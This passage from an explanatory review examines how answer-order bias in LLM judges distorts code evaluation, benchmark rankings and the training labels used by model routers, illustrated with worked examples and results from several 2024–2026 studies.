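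None of these tests measured code separately. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, which includes coding questions. GPT-5.4 gave an answer the same score on a repeat run only 73% of the time, though the figures suggest a sample of only about 60 answers. Yagubyan's single-answer scores also varied between runs and sometimes ranked answers differently from the pairwise verdicts.

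### Reward models

A reward model is a language model with an extra final layer that turns a task and an answer into a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers, adjusting it until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. Most reward models read one answer at a time, so the order of the answers can't affect their scores. The scores also don't vary through random word choice, and because they are decimals, they rarely tie.

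Not every model called a reward model scores answers separately, however. RM-R1 (the "RM" stands for "reward model") reads both answers together, and it favoured the second one throughout *CodeJudgeBench*.

Freedom from order effects doesn't make a reward model accurate. AceCodeRM, which its developers trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs, scores each answer separately. Jiang and colleagues tested two sizes:

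| Task | AceCodeRM-7B | AceCodeRM-32B | Qwen3-14B, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 57.6% | 60.5% | 74.6% |
| Code repair | 45.6% | 51.5% | 73.6% |
| Test writing | 59.2% | 56.6% | 67.5% |

On code repair, the smaller version of AceCodeRM scored below chance, and the larger one was hardly better. Their training data may explain some of this weakness, because AceCodeRM learned from programs written by GPT-4o, while the benchmark's programs come from stronger models and contain subtler bugs. The two small reward models that Mittal and colleagues tested also matched developers' choices poorly. Neither study covers the newest reward models, so a better one may exist, but the absence of position bias is not a reason to expect one.

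### When separate scores are worth it

A capable judge can usually pick the better of two programs more accurately by comparing them in both orders than by scoring each separately. Comparison was more accurate for all ten judges in *CodeJudgeBench*. In *WebDevJudge*, GPT-4.1 matched experts on 70% of web page pairs when it compared the pages and 61% when it scored them separately. Weak judges can be an exception. Across all of RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% accuracy with averaged separate scores and 76.8% with its best pairwise method.

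Scoring each answer separately becomes cheaper relative to comparing pairs as the number of models grows, especially if the judge would otherwise compare every pair in both orders. The savings could pay for scoring each answer several times, which would reduce random variation and break some ties.

A developer may only need to know whether a cheap model's patch is good enough to use. A pairwise verdict can't establish that, because both patches may be broken. Scoring the patch on its own can establish it directly, but the result depends on a pass mark, so the developer should keep the layout of the scoring prompt fixed and recheck the pass mark if the layout changes.

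## What does order-dependent grading do to benchmark scores and rankings?

Many benchmarks use pairwise grading for its accuracy, despite its sensitivity to order. Suppose a judge compares two coding models on 100 tasks. One of them, model X, wins 45 tasks in either order and loses 35 in either order. On the other 20, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. Model X's win rate then depends on where the benchmark puts its answers:

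| Slot of model X's answers | Tasks won | Win rate | Elo lead over its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 45 + 20 | 65% | 108 points |
| Always second | 45 | 45% | −35 points |
| Random for each task | 45 + about 10 | 55% on average | about 35 points |

The last column uses the Elo scale, a common way to display Bradley–Terry strengths, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The programs and the judge are the same in every row, but model X loses the match if its answers always come second.

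When slots are assigned at random, each of the 20 order-dependent tasks is a coin toss. The number that model X wins has a standard deviation of √(20 × ½ × ½), or about 2.2, which is 2.2 points of win rate. Model X's win rate falls between 51% and 59% in about 96% of random assignments, and its rival scores higher in fewer than 1%.

The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the random choice of answer order. If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the win rate has a standard error of 4.4 points when the judge grades every pair in both orders and the benchmark averages the results. Grading each pair in just one random order raises the standard error to only 5.0 points.

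A larger benchmark reduces the random variation from answer order. If a share *F* of *n* tasks depends on order, randomizing the order adds a standard deviation of ½√(*F*/*n*), which is 0.7 points for 1,000 tasks with the same 20%. The 20-point difference between always showing a model first and always showing it second stays the same at any benchmark size, and ordinary error bars don't include this difference. Someone who always showed model X first would calculate a 95% interval of about 56% to 74%, which excludes the balanced result of 55%.

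### When order cancels out and when it favors one model

Many benchmarks compare every model with the same baseline model. If the baseline's answers always come second and the judge adds the same bonus to every first answer, every other model's win rate rises. These models still rank in the same order relative to each other, because a better model still gets a higher win rate. But the baseline's own score is 50% by definition, so models slightly worse than the baseline can appear to beat it.

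The ranking itself can change if some models have more order-dependent tasks than others. Here is model X again, next to a model Y with fewer of them, each compared with the same baseline:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in either order | 45 | 54 |
| Loses in either order | 35 | 40 |
| First slot wins | 20 | 6 |
| Win rate if always first | 65% | 60% |
| Win rate if always second | 45% | 54% |
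| Win rate with balanced orders | 55% | 57% |

Model Y scores slightly higher than model X when answer orders are balanced, but the ranking reverses when the baseline always comes second. Verdicts flip most often in close contests, so a fixed order can shift scores most for models about as good as the baseline.

Benchmarks that compare every pair of models can also produce misleading rankings if the program works down a list, comparing each model with those below it and always putting the earlier model's answer first. Suppose the list has five equally good models, and the judge automatically picks the first answer on 20% of tasks and splits the rest evenly. The models will then rank in list order, winning 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40% of their comparisons.

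Position bias can produce results that no ranking fits. With three equally good models, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A if each winner's answer was shown first. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* finds such cycles in LLM judges' preferences on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general questions that compares every model with GPT-4 Turbo. It identifies position bias as one source of misleading preferences. When preferences form a cycle, a model's rank can depend on which model serves as the baseline.

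Random slots, drawn separately for each comparison, prevent all of these advantages on average. So does grading every pair in both orders.

### Balanced orders still shrink the differences

Balancing the orders keeps the better model ahead but makes its lead look smaller. Model X won 56% of the 80 tasks whose verdicts didn't depend on order, but the other 20 were effectively coin tosses and pulled its overall win rate down to 55%. The lead shrinks more when the judge is more biased. If the judge picks by position on half of all tasks, a model that wins 80% of the tasks decided on merit has a balanced win rate of only 65%.

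Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, calculated how much this matters for leaderboards that combine several judges. Some of these leaderboards extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge a sensitivity, γ, which measures how strongly its verdicts respond to a difference in quality. OSCAR adds a slot term, β, like the δ in *DSArena*:

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\gamma (s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}}) + \beta)}}$$

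Here *s* is the strength of the model that wrote each answer, and a tie counts as half a win. The formula converts the perceived lead plus fixed bonus described earlier into a probability. The full version also has terms for the lengths of the answers and for whether the judge is from the same model family as one of the models that wrote them.

Let *D* be the judge's net preference for the first slot when the answers are equally good, so that the first answer wins with probability (1 + *D*)/2 and the second with probability (1 − *D*)/2. Now give one answer a tiny advantage in quality. The logistic curve in the formula has a convenient property: where its height is *p*, its slope is *p*(1 − *p*). The better answer's chance of winning therefore rises with its advantage at a rate of

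$$\gamma \cdot \frac{1+D}{2} \cdot \frac{1-D}{2} = \frac{\gamma\,(1-D^2)}{4}$$

This rate is the same whether the better answer comes first or second, so averaging the two orders doesn't change it. The rate would be γ/4 for a judge with no slot preference. Leaving the slot out of the analysis therefore gives an estimate of about γ(1 − *D*²) for the judge's sensitivity, instead of γ.

| First slot's share of wins between equal answers | *D* | Sensitivity that remains |
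|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 99% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 19% |

Slot preferences have little effect unless they are large. If an unbiased judge picks the better of two answers 73% of the time, a judge with the same sensitivity and a *D* of 0.8 picks it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average over the two orders is 60%.

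This is why balancing or averaging the orders doesn't solve the problem. It removes the first slot's advantage, so two equally good answers each win half the time. But on most close pairs, this judge picks whichever answer comes first, and averaging its two verdicts gives a draw that doesn't show which answer was better.

Unbalanced orders reduce sensitivity more than balanced ones. When β is 1, the first of two equal answers wins 73% of the time, and the formula gives a remaining sensitivity of 79% under balanced orders. Liu and colleagues calculate that it drops to 53% if the better answer comes first in only 40% of comparisons. They also point out that orders must be balanced for each judge and each pair of models. A model that comes first in exactly half of its comparisons overall could still gain from order if it always came first against its closest rivals and second against models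 it would beat anyway.

The shrinkage is mostly harmless when a leaderboard uses one judge and balanced orders. It reduces all the differences between similar models by about the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, though telling close models apart takes more tasks. The risk is greater with several judges, because some methods give less influence to judges with low sensitivity. A judge that can recognize good answers might then lose influence because of a slot preference that the analysis could have modeled.

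Giving such a judge less influence is still partly justified. On a close pair, one verdict from a judge with a *D* of 0.8 provides only 36% as much statistical information as one from an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity, even when the analysis accounts for which answer came first. That falls to 13% if the judge sees each pair in one random order and nobody records the order.

### Does a slot term improve real rankings?

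Liu and colleagues tested OSCAR on 65,208 existing verdicts from four general datasets, none specific to code. In the dataset they studied most closely, 18 judges compared 45 models on 990 questions. They estimated each judge's slot preference on 594 of the questions, then estimated the judge's sensitivity on 198 others, with and without the slot term.

The formula predicted the shrinkage well. For the 15 judges where a comparison was possible, the observed ratio between the two sensitivities was on average within 3% of 1 − *D*². For example, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the analysis included the slot.

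The other three judges had an estimated sensitivity of zero in at least one of the two analyses. One of them, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, chose the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. Its estimated sensitivity was still zero with the slot term, because its verdicts hardly reflected the quality of the answers and a correction can't supply that missing information.

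Averaging both orders worked nearly as well as the slot term for most judges. The median sensitivity after averaging was 93% of the value with the slot term, but for Llama-4-Scout it was 54%.

The slot term also improved predictions of the judges' verdicts on new questions. Liu and colleagues measured this with log loss, which is lower when a prediction gives more probability to the actual outcome. Predicting 50% every time scores 0.693.

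| Dataset | Log loss without slot | Log loss with slot | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 0.623 | 0.482 | 23% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.505 | 17% |
| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.437 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.529 | 14% |

Adding the answers' lengths or the model families instead made much less difference. The reductions are strong evidence that order influenced many of these verdicts. They don't show that the slot term makes rankings more accurate, because it can improve predictions of a biased judge's verdicts without showing which model is better.

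Liu and colleagues compared the rankings on MT-bench with 1,689 human votes on the same answers. Without the slot term, the LLM judges' verdicts ranked claude-v1 first among the six models. Adding the term moved GPT-4 to first place, and the whole ranking then matched the one from the human votes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only the top two models changed places. When Liu and colleagues used the models' strengths to predict individual human votes, the slot term lowered the log loss by only 1.5%.

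The choice of judges changed more. On three of the four datasets, including the slot term would change which judges a benchmark dropped if it removed the three least sensitive. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B moved from 19th to 15th of 20 judges.

In a simulation where the models' true strengths were known, 95% confidence intervals calculated without correcting for bias contained the true win probability only 55% of the time with 1,000 verdicts. With 10,000 verdicts, they contained it only 36% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values. Slot preference was not the only cause of this low coverage, since the simulated judges also favored longer answers and models from their own family, and length affected which answer came first.

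### Stable rankings from unstable verdicts

Rankings can look very stable even when the verdicts behind them are hard to explain. Arena-Hard Auto, an influential benchmark, uses 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users and grades each model's answers against those of a baseline model. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which describes the benchmark, acknowledges that the questions may lean toward technical subjects.

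In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) audited this benchmark with four judges. Each judge rated the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The five ratings left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71% unexplained with reasoning turned on and about 90% with it turned off.

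Feuer and colleagues then applied the benchmark's usual scoring, which turns the verdicts into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a slight one, and fits a Bradley–Terry model. After this, the ratings explained 99.8% of the variation. They conclude that the scoring hides real uncertainty and makes the ranking look stable.

Some of that uncertainty disappears legitimately because random errors cancel out over hundreds of questions. But a judge that consistently favors one answer position also produces stable results, and these are wrong if the models don't appear equally often in each position. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the judge graded well. The audit looked at how judges used the criteria and did not measure how much of the unexplained variation came from answer order.

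Arena-Hard Auto estimates its error bars with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the recorded verdicts and recalculates the ranking. The error bars reflect chance variation in which questions are in the benchmark, but they can't show the effect of a fixed answer order, because a model whose answer was shown first in every recorded comparison is also shown first in every new sample.

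Even a few wrong verdicts can matter at the top of a leaderboard, where models are often almost level. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched for the smallest number of verdicts that they would have to reverse to change the leading model:

| Dataset | Who gave the verdicts | Verdicts | Reversals needed |
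|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 55k sample | people | 57,477 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judges | LLMs | 49,938 | 6 |
| WebDev Arena | people | 10,501 | 12 |
| MT-bench | people | 3,355 | 46 |

These are worst cases, because the search picked the most influential verdicts. Reversing verdicts at random barely changed the rankings. If a benchmark assigns slots at random, errors from position bias should behave more like the random reversals. If it always puts one model first, all the errors favor that model, and a slot preference that decides even 1% of its comparisons could change the leader.

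Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which one model had to overtake another by more than the margins of error. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, which is a good reason to treat two models as tied when their margins overlap.

### Choosing the best of several programs

Developers also use judges to pick the best of several programs written for the same task. Position bias can do more harm here, because the working program may have to win several comparisons in a row.

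In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, each task has one working program and two broken ones. The working program is compared with each broken one, and comes first in one comparison and second in the other. One judge is unaffected by order and picks the working program in both comparisons on 72 tasks and in neither on the other 28. A second judge recognizes the working program on 44 tasks and picks whichever program comes first on the other 56. Both judges are right in 72% of single comparisons, because the second judge is right in half of its comparisons on those 56 tasks. But on each of those tasks the working program loses the comparison in which it comes second, so the second judge finds it on only 44 tasks.

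Jiang and colleagues ran a test of this kind for *CodeJudgeBench*. They took five solutions to each problem from one coding model, ran the unit tests, and paired each correct solution with all the incorrect ones, alternating the slots. A judge succeeded only if it preferred the correct solution every time. The table compares the results with accuracy on single pairs in the main code generation test:

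| Judge | Single pairs | Best of five, Gemini 2.5 Pro's code | Best of five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 42.5% | 81.9% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 72.9% | 29.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.4% | 37.2% | 65.2% |
| RM-R1-32B | 65.8% | 39.4% | 51.0% |

AceReason and Qwen3-14B do equally well on single pairs, but AceReason falls behind when the correct program has to beat every incorrect one. Jiang and colleagues suggest position bias as the likely cause, because AceReason's accuracy changed with the order of the answers.

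That explanation is plausible but unproven. The test covers only a few hundred problems per coding model, so the four-point gap on Claude's code could easily be chance, and the seven-point gap on Gemini's code is statistically borderline. The single-pair results also cover programs from seven coding models, so AceReason may be worse at judging Gemini's code than its overall accuracy suggests.

Position bias also may not explain the size of the gap. In the main test, order changed accuracy by at most 14 points for any judge. If the comparisons were independent of one another, a bias of that size would lower AceReason's chance of getting four in a row right by only about half a point. Position bias could lower it by seven points only if its effects clustered on certain problems, as in the 100-task illustration, or if the bias was much stronger on individual problems but in opposite directions,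 so that it partly canceled in the average.

RM-R1-32B doesn't fit the explanation well either. Despite its consistent bias toward the answer in the second slot, it did better than both AceReason and Qwen3-14B on Gemini's code, though it did worse than both on Claude's. To measure how much order contributes, researchers would need each judge's flip rate on these programs.

### How coding leaderboards handle order

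AutoCodeArena is a leaderboard for coding models in which an LLM grades programs in pairs. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a cheaper substitute for collecting human votes. Each model writes programs for 600 requests, ranging from websites and games to scientific computing. The system runs the programs and gives the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the code, the output and any screenshots, along with the same material from a baseline model, GPT-4.1. The judge chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", and a Bradley–Terry model converts the verdicts into scores.

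The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the ranking because it might favor its own programs. They describe no similar safeguard against position bias. Their description of the benchmark, the judge's prompt, and the instructions published by BigCode, the project that released the software, include no rule about which answer comes first. The software may still swap or randomize the answers, because AutoCodeArena follows the method of Arena-Hard Auto.

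If 20% of the verdicts depended on order, assigning slots at random would add a standard deviation of only 0.9 points to a win rate over 600 requests, but always putting GPT-4.1 in the same slot would move a model's win rate 10 points from what it would be if both orders were used equally. GPT-5 leads the published ranking by a wide margin and would probably stay on top either way, but it would be unclear whether models scoring near 50% belong above or below GPT-4.1.

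Other benchmarks take clearer precautions. For a benchmark of AI agents that make documents, web pages, videos and other products, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, had an LLM compare each pair in both orders. They recorded conflicting verdicts as ties before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. The table sets this beside the practice of the coding benchmarks described earlier:

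| Benchmark | Who grades | How it handles order |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeArena | LLM, in pairs | no published rule |
| Li, Mu and colleagues' agent benchmark | LLM, in pairs | both orders, conflicts become ties |
| *Interaction-as-a-Judge* | LLM, in pairs | both orders, results averaged |
| FrontierCode | LLM, one answer at a time | no rival answer in the prompt |
| *ArtifactsBench* | LLM, one answer at a time | no rival answer in the prompt |
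| *Copilot Arena* | developers, in pairs | random order |
| *DSArena* | users, in pairs | random order |

Some well-known coding leaderboards don't use an LLM judge. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* page describes the successor to WebDev Arena, where people compare websites from two anonymous models and vote, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. Any order effect would come from the voters.

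A leaderboard that uses pairwise grading is much easier to check if its operators record which answer came first along with each verdict. Many analyses keep only the names of the winner and the loser. That is enough to fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but not to add a term for answer order later or to find out whether one model came first more often than the others.

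## What does it do to the labels that train model routers?

Even when errors from answer order cancel out in a leaderboard's averages, they remain in the individual verdicts that a router learns from.

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, set out a training recipe that later studies of routers regularly cite. Their router chooses between a strong model, GPT-4, and a cheap one, Mixtral 8x7B. By their estimate GPT-4 cost about 100 times as much per token. The recipe has four steps:

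1. Both models answer a large number of requests.
2. Someone records which answer won. Ong and colleagues used about 65,000 votes by people on Chatbot Arena, between 64 models that they grouped by strength, and added about 120,000 verdicts from GPT-4 as the judge. They chose requests that already had GPT-4 answers, which kept the cost of the judge's labels to about $700.
3. The router learns to predict, from the request alone, the chance that the strong model wins. One version does this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the labeled requests, with more weight on those that resemble the new one.
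4. The operator sets a cost threshold. A request goes to the strong model if its predicted chance of winning reaches the threshold, and to the cheap model otherwise.

The judge's labels helped a lot. The best router had to send 25% of requests to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between the two models on MT-bench when it was trained on human votes alone, and 13% when the judge's labels were added. An LLM also graded MT-bench, but the labels helped on school mathematics too, where answers are either right or wrong. All four types of router did slightly worse than random routing on the mathematics test without the judge's labels, and better with them. Labels can evidently be useful even if some are wrong. None of the tests concerned code, apart from a few questions in MT-bench.

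Ong and colleagues write in a footnote that they followed the advice of Zheng and colleagues for reducing bias in GPT-4's verdicts. They don't say which advice, and Zheng's group suggested both grading each pair in two orders and choosing the order at random. Ong's group probably graded each pair only once, unless the judged answers were unusually short. At the GPT-4 price they quote, showing the judge every pair once would cost about $750 if requests and answers were of average length for their training data, before counting the judge's instructions and replies.

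### From false labels to wrong routes

Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on a quarter of the pairs, and is right on the rest. Let *p* be the true chance that the strong model gives the better answer to a certain kind of request. If the strong model's answer always comes first, it wins all the order-dependent pairs, and with enough data the router learns

$$0.75\,p + 0.25$$

If the order is random, the strong model wins half of those pairs. Half of the order-dependent labels are then wrong, so the share of wrong labels, *e*, is 12.5%. A wrong label turns a win for either model into a win for the other, and the router learns

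$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p(1-2e) + e$$

| True chance that the strong model is better | Learned, strong model always first | Learned, strong model always second | Learned, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 15% | 27.5% |
| 5% | 28.8% | 3.8% | 16.3% |

With a threshold of 25%, requests in the second row from the bottom should go to the cheap model. A router trained on labels from judging the answers in random order sends them to the strong model. If the strong model's answer always came first, the learned chance never falls below 25%, so the router sends every request to the strong model and saves no money. If half of all requests were in the 90% row and half in the 20% row, either mistake would nearly double the bill at the prices above.

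Randomizing the answer order pulls every prediction toward 50%, so whether the router spends too much or too little depends on its threshold. With a threshold of 25%, it overspends on requests whose true chance is between 16.7% and 25%. With a threshold of 75%, it underspends on requests whose true chance is between 75% and 83.3%. With a threshold of 50%, it makes neither error.

All three columns still keep the requests in the right order, so an operator can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold to fit a budget, for example one that sends 30% of requests to the strong model. Ong and colleagues set their thresholds this way when they tested their routers. The noise then mainly increases the amount of training data needed. Near 50%, differences between kinds of request shrink to three quarters of their true size, so detecting them equally well takes about 1.8 times as many labels.

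Adjusting the router's threshold can correct for order effects only if they are equal across all kinds of request. Suppose the strong model is better on 30% of requests for short scripts, where order never matters, and on 20% of requests for database code, where order decides 60% of the verdicts. With random order, the router learns 30% for the scripts and 38% for the database code. It therefore favors database code when choosing what to send to the strong model, because the judge was less reliable there, even though the strong model is more often better on scripts. No threshold can fix that ranking.

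Uneven effects are likely for code, since the judges that Mittal and colleagues tested were less consistent on edits than on completions.

Testing the router on more labels from the same judge may not reveal this distortion. If the strong model's answer also comes first throughout the test set, a router that sends every query to that model will seem to do well. At least part of the test set needs labels from another source.

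### The nearest thing to a fixed order

No known study has swapped the order of the answers used to produce routing labels for code and counted how many labels change. The closest studies examine other kinds of label noise, mostly on general text.

One router study seems to have shown the judge the two models' answers in a fixed order. In *Meta-Router*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained routers to choose between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B on 5,000 medical conversations, using GPT-5-mini to compare the two models' answers. The published prompt asks for 1 if Response A is better, −1 if Response B is better and 0 if they are about equal, and the study uses that number directly as the stronger model's advantage. Read literally, this means Gemini's answer was always Response A. The paper doesn't mention swapping the order, though the software may have done so.

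They study how to correct biased comparisons with a small number of better labels. To make these "gold" labels, they had GPT-5-mini score each answer separately against a checklist written by physicians, then took the difference between the two scores. The labels still come from an LLM, but it never saw both answers in the same prompt.

If *m*(*q*) is the average gold label for a request *q*, and *η*(*q*) is the average label from direct comparison, the correction is

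$$\Delta(q) = m(q) - \eta(q)$$

Each request in the training data has only one of the two labels, so nobody can subtract one from the other to get Δ. The same problem arises in medicine, where a patient either receives a treatment or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues use methods from that field to estimate Δ from similar requests, add the estimate to every comparison label, and train the router on the corrected labels together with the gold ones.

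The correction has to depend on the request, even for a simple position bias. In the earlier example with the strong model always first, a request where that model has a true 20% chance of winning should have an average label of −0.6 on the scale from −1 to 1, but gets −0.2, so it needs a correction of −0.4. A request where the true chance is 90% needs a correction of only −0.05, because the strong model would have won most comparisons anyway. Subtracting the same constant from every label would overcorrect some requests and undercorrect others.

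Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with 100, 500 or 1,000 gold labels, and tested the routers on gold labels for 500 other requests. Mixing the two kinds of label without a correction gained little. The corrected routers did better, especially when there were few gold labels. The experiment can't show how much of the bias came from answer order, because the two kinds of label also differed in their criteria and in whether the judge had a checklist.

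For code, unit tests could supply the gold labels. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs both kinds of label to cover the same kinds of request. Tests exist mostly for well-defined programming tasks, while developers need judges to grade answers about design or explanations of errors. A correction learned on contest problems may not apply to those answers.

### When the judge misjudges one model more than the other

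An error that lowers both models' grades equally does little harm to a routing label, because the label depends on the difference between them. Garg and Sagtani (2026) give an example of an unequal error in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*. Four Gemma 4 models answered 51,689 requests, and another copy of one of them graded each answer separately as 0, 1 or 2, so answer order could not affect the grades. The routing label for each request was the cheapest model that scored 2.

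Two of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, so Garg and Sagtani could compare the judge's grades with the answer key:

| Benchmark and measure | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain from the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU, answer key | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA, judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA, answer key | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

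The judge's grades understate the benefit of the largest model by 13 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and overstate it by about 10 points on MedQA, a medical exam. Part of the MMLU error comes from a tight length limit, which cut off 65% of the answers. The judge often marked down a cut-off answer even when the model had found the right option.

Garg and Sagtani conclude that such errors lower routers' performance by 13 to 17 percentage points, but their experiments don't support that figure. The 13 points are the difference between the two estimates of the gain on MMLU, and the 17 adds an allowance for cut-off answers. Neither figure comes from training a router on corrected labels and measuring the improvement. The routers in the study were trained only on 12,000 general instructions that have no answer key. The misgraded MMLU and MedQA answers were used only for testing, so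 they can't have affected the training.

Those routers did fail, but for another reason. The smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of the training requests, and the routers learned to choose it almost every time. The result was the same when Garg and Sagtani replaced the information about each request with random numbers or shuffled the labels, so the imbalance between the labels was enough to cause the failure. A router trained with a method that gave the rarer labels more weight did choose the larger models, but its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%.

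A fixed answer order can create the same kind of imbalance. If order decides a large share of labels and always favors the strong model, a router may learn to choose the strong model for nearly every request, regardless of its content.

### Labels from a single attempt

Even a perfect judge can produce an unreliable routing label, because a model may answer the same request well once and badly the next time. In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in six models on science questions, mathematics problems and reading comprehension. They had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways without changing its meaning, and every model answered each version five times. The data sets supply the right answers, so the study used no LLM judge.

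The best of the six models changed between single attempts on 97% of the science questions, 67% of the reading questions and 65% of the mathematics problems. These numbers aren't comparable with a judge's flip rate, because several of the models are often about equally good and one lucky or unlucky answer can change the winner.

Lai and colleagues then trained seven kinds of router on labels from single attempts and on labels that combined all 25. They tested each on the three data sets, with rewritten requests and with repeated answers. Routers trained on the combined labels did better in 40 of the 42 comparisons, usually by one to four points on a scale where perfect answers at no cost would score 100.

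Some of that gain came from penalizing models whose results varied a lot, which the combined labels did in addition to reducing noise. For the one router that Lai and colleagues examined in detail, the average score rose from 61.2 to 62.6 with averaging alone, and to 64.8 with the penalty as well. Three rewrites with three answers each worked almost as well as five rewrites with five.

*Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports the same kind of improvement for Qwen2.5 models on science questions. Labels based on repeated evaluations balanced quality and cost better than labels based on one attempt.

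These results make it plausible that noise from answer order harms routers too, since a router trains on a wrong label the same way whatever caused the error. But averaging over 25 new attempts, which reduces the noise from single attempts, leaves the position bias in place if the strong model's answer always comes first.

### Do wrong labels matter much?

Answer order mostly changes the verdict when two answers are close in quality, so many of the wrong labels may do little harm. If 10% of labels name the wrong model, but the two answers in those cases differ in quality by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, following the wrong labels lowers quality by an average of 0.005 per request.

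*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) offers some support for this. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored three models' answers to 2,000 requests, one answer at a time, so the noise comes from the choice of judge rather than answer order. The table groups the requests by how far apart DeepSeek-R1 scored the models. Agreement on the full ranking is measured by a coefficient that equals 1 if all three judges rank the models identically.

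| Score gap | Agreement on the full ranking | GPT-4.1-mini names the same best model | Claude names the same best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 0.17 | 57.5% | 48.3% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.29 | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.43 | 44.9% | 39.5% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.57 | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| 0.30 or more | 0.71 | 56.3% | 58.0% |

The judges agree much more on the full ranking when the gap is large. But their agreement on the best model, which is what matters for routing, hardly rises from the top row to the bottom. This is probably because a large gap usually means one model did badly, so the judges agree on which model is worst but still disagree about which of the other two is better.

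Taberner-Miller also calculated the cost of the disagreements. A router that always chose DeepSeek-R1's favorite would get at least 97.4% of the best possible score from either of the other judges. In the opposite direction, it would get 95.8%. These percentages sound reassuring, but they are high mainly because the models are close. Always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, does better still:

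| Judge that grades the result | Always Gemini | Following another judge's favorites | Following its own favorites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.966 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.964 | 0.953 to 0.955 | 0.979 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.928 | 0.915 to 0.923 | 0.948 |

A judge's favorite model for each request was a worse guide to quality, as graded by any other judge, than the model that was best on average. Ties may explain part of this, since many scores were close to the maximum and the choice between equal scores is arbitrary. The comparison also ignores cost, and Gemini was by far the most expensive of the three. Still, it suggests that wrong labels did little harm here partly because the labels for individual requests contained little that another judge would confirm.

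Taberner-Miller's main result held whichever judge supplied the scores. The router learned to choose better than at random, cutting the shortfall from the best possible choices by 52% to 61%. So a comparison between routing methods can be fairly robust even if the judges disagree on half of the individual labels.

The argument about minor mistakes is weaker for code, because a bug that the judge overlooks, like the sorting bug in the median task, can make a serious mistake look like a choice between two nearly equal answers.

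In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a different reason to doubt that noisy labels are the main problem. They compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and the best five differed by an average of only 0.22 points. All of them scored 10 to 30 points below an oracle, an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly.

Part of that gap could be due to luck. With nine models and one attempt each, a weak model sometimes answers correctly by chance, which raises the oracle's accuracy. Lu and colleagues checked this by asking each model ten times and counting it as correct only if most of its answers were. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, so about 93% of its lead over the best router remained.

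That rules out lucky answers as the main explanation for the gap, but it is weaker evidence about how many labels changed. The oracle succeeds if at least one of nine models is right, so its accuracy can stay the same even if the set of successful models changes on many requests. Similarly, a judge's accuracy can stay the same while its verdicts flip.

Stronger evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who increased the training set from 23,000 to 302,000 requests and found that average accuracy rose by only 0.47 points. When they also used a larger text encoder and full retraining, the gain was 1.24 points. Random errors matter less as the number of labels grows, so the extra data should have helped considerably if those errors were holding the routers back. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general, and that the text of a request reveals too little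 about which model will succeed on it.

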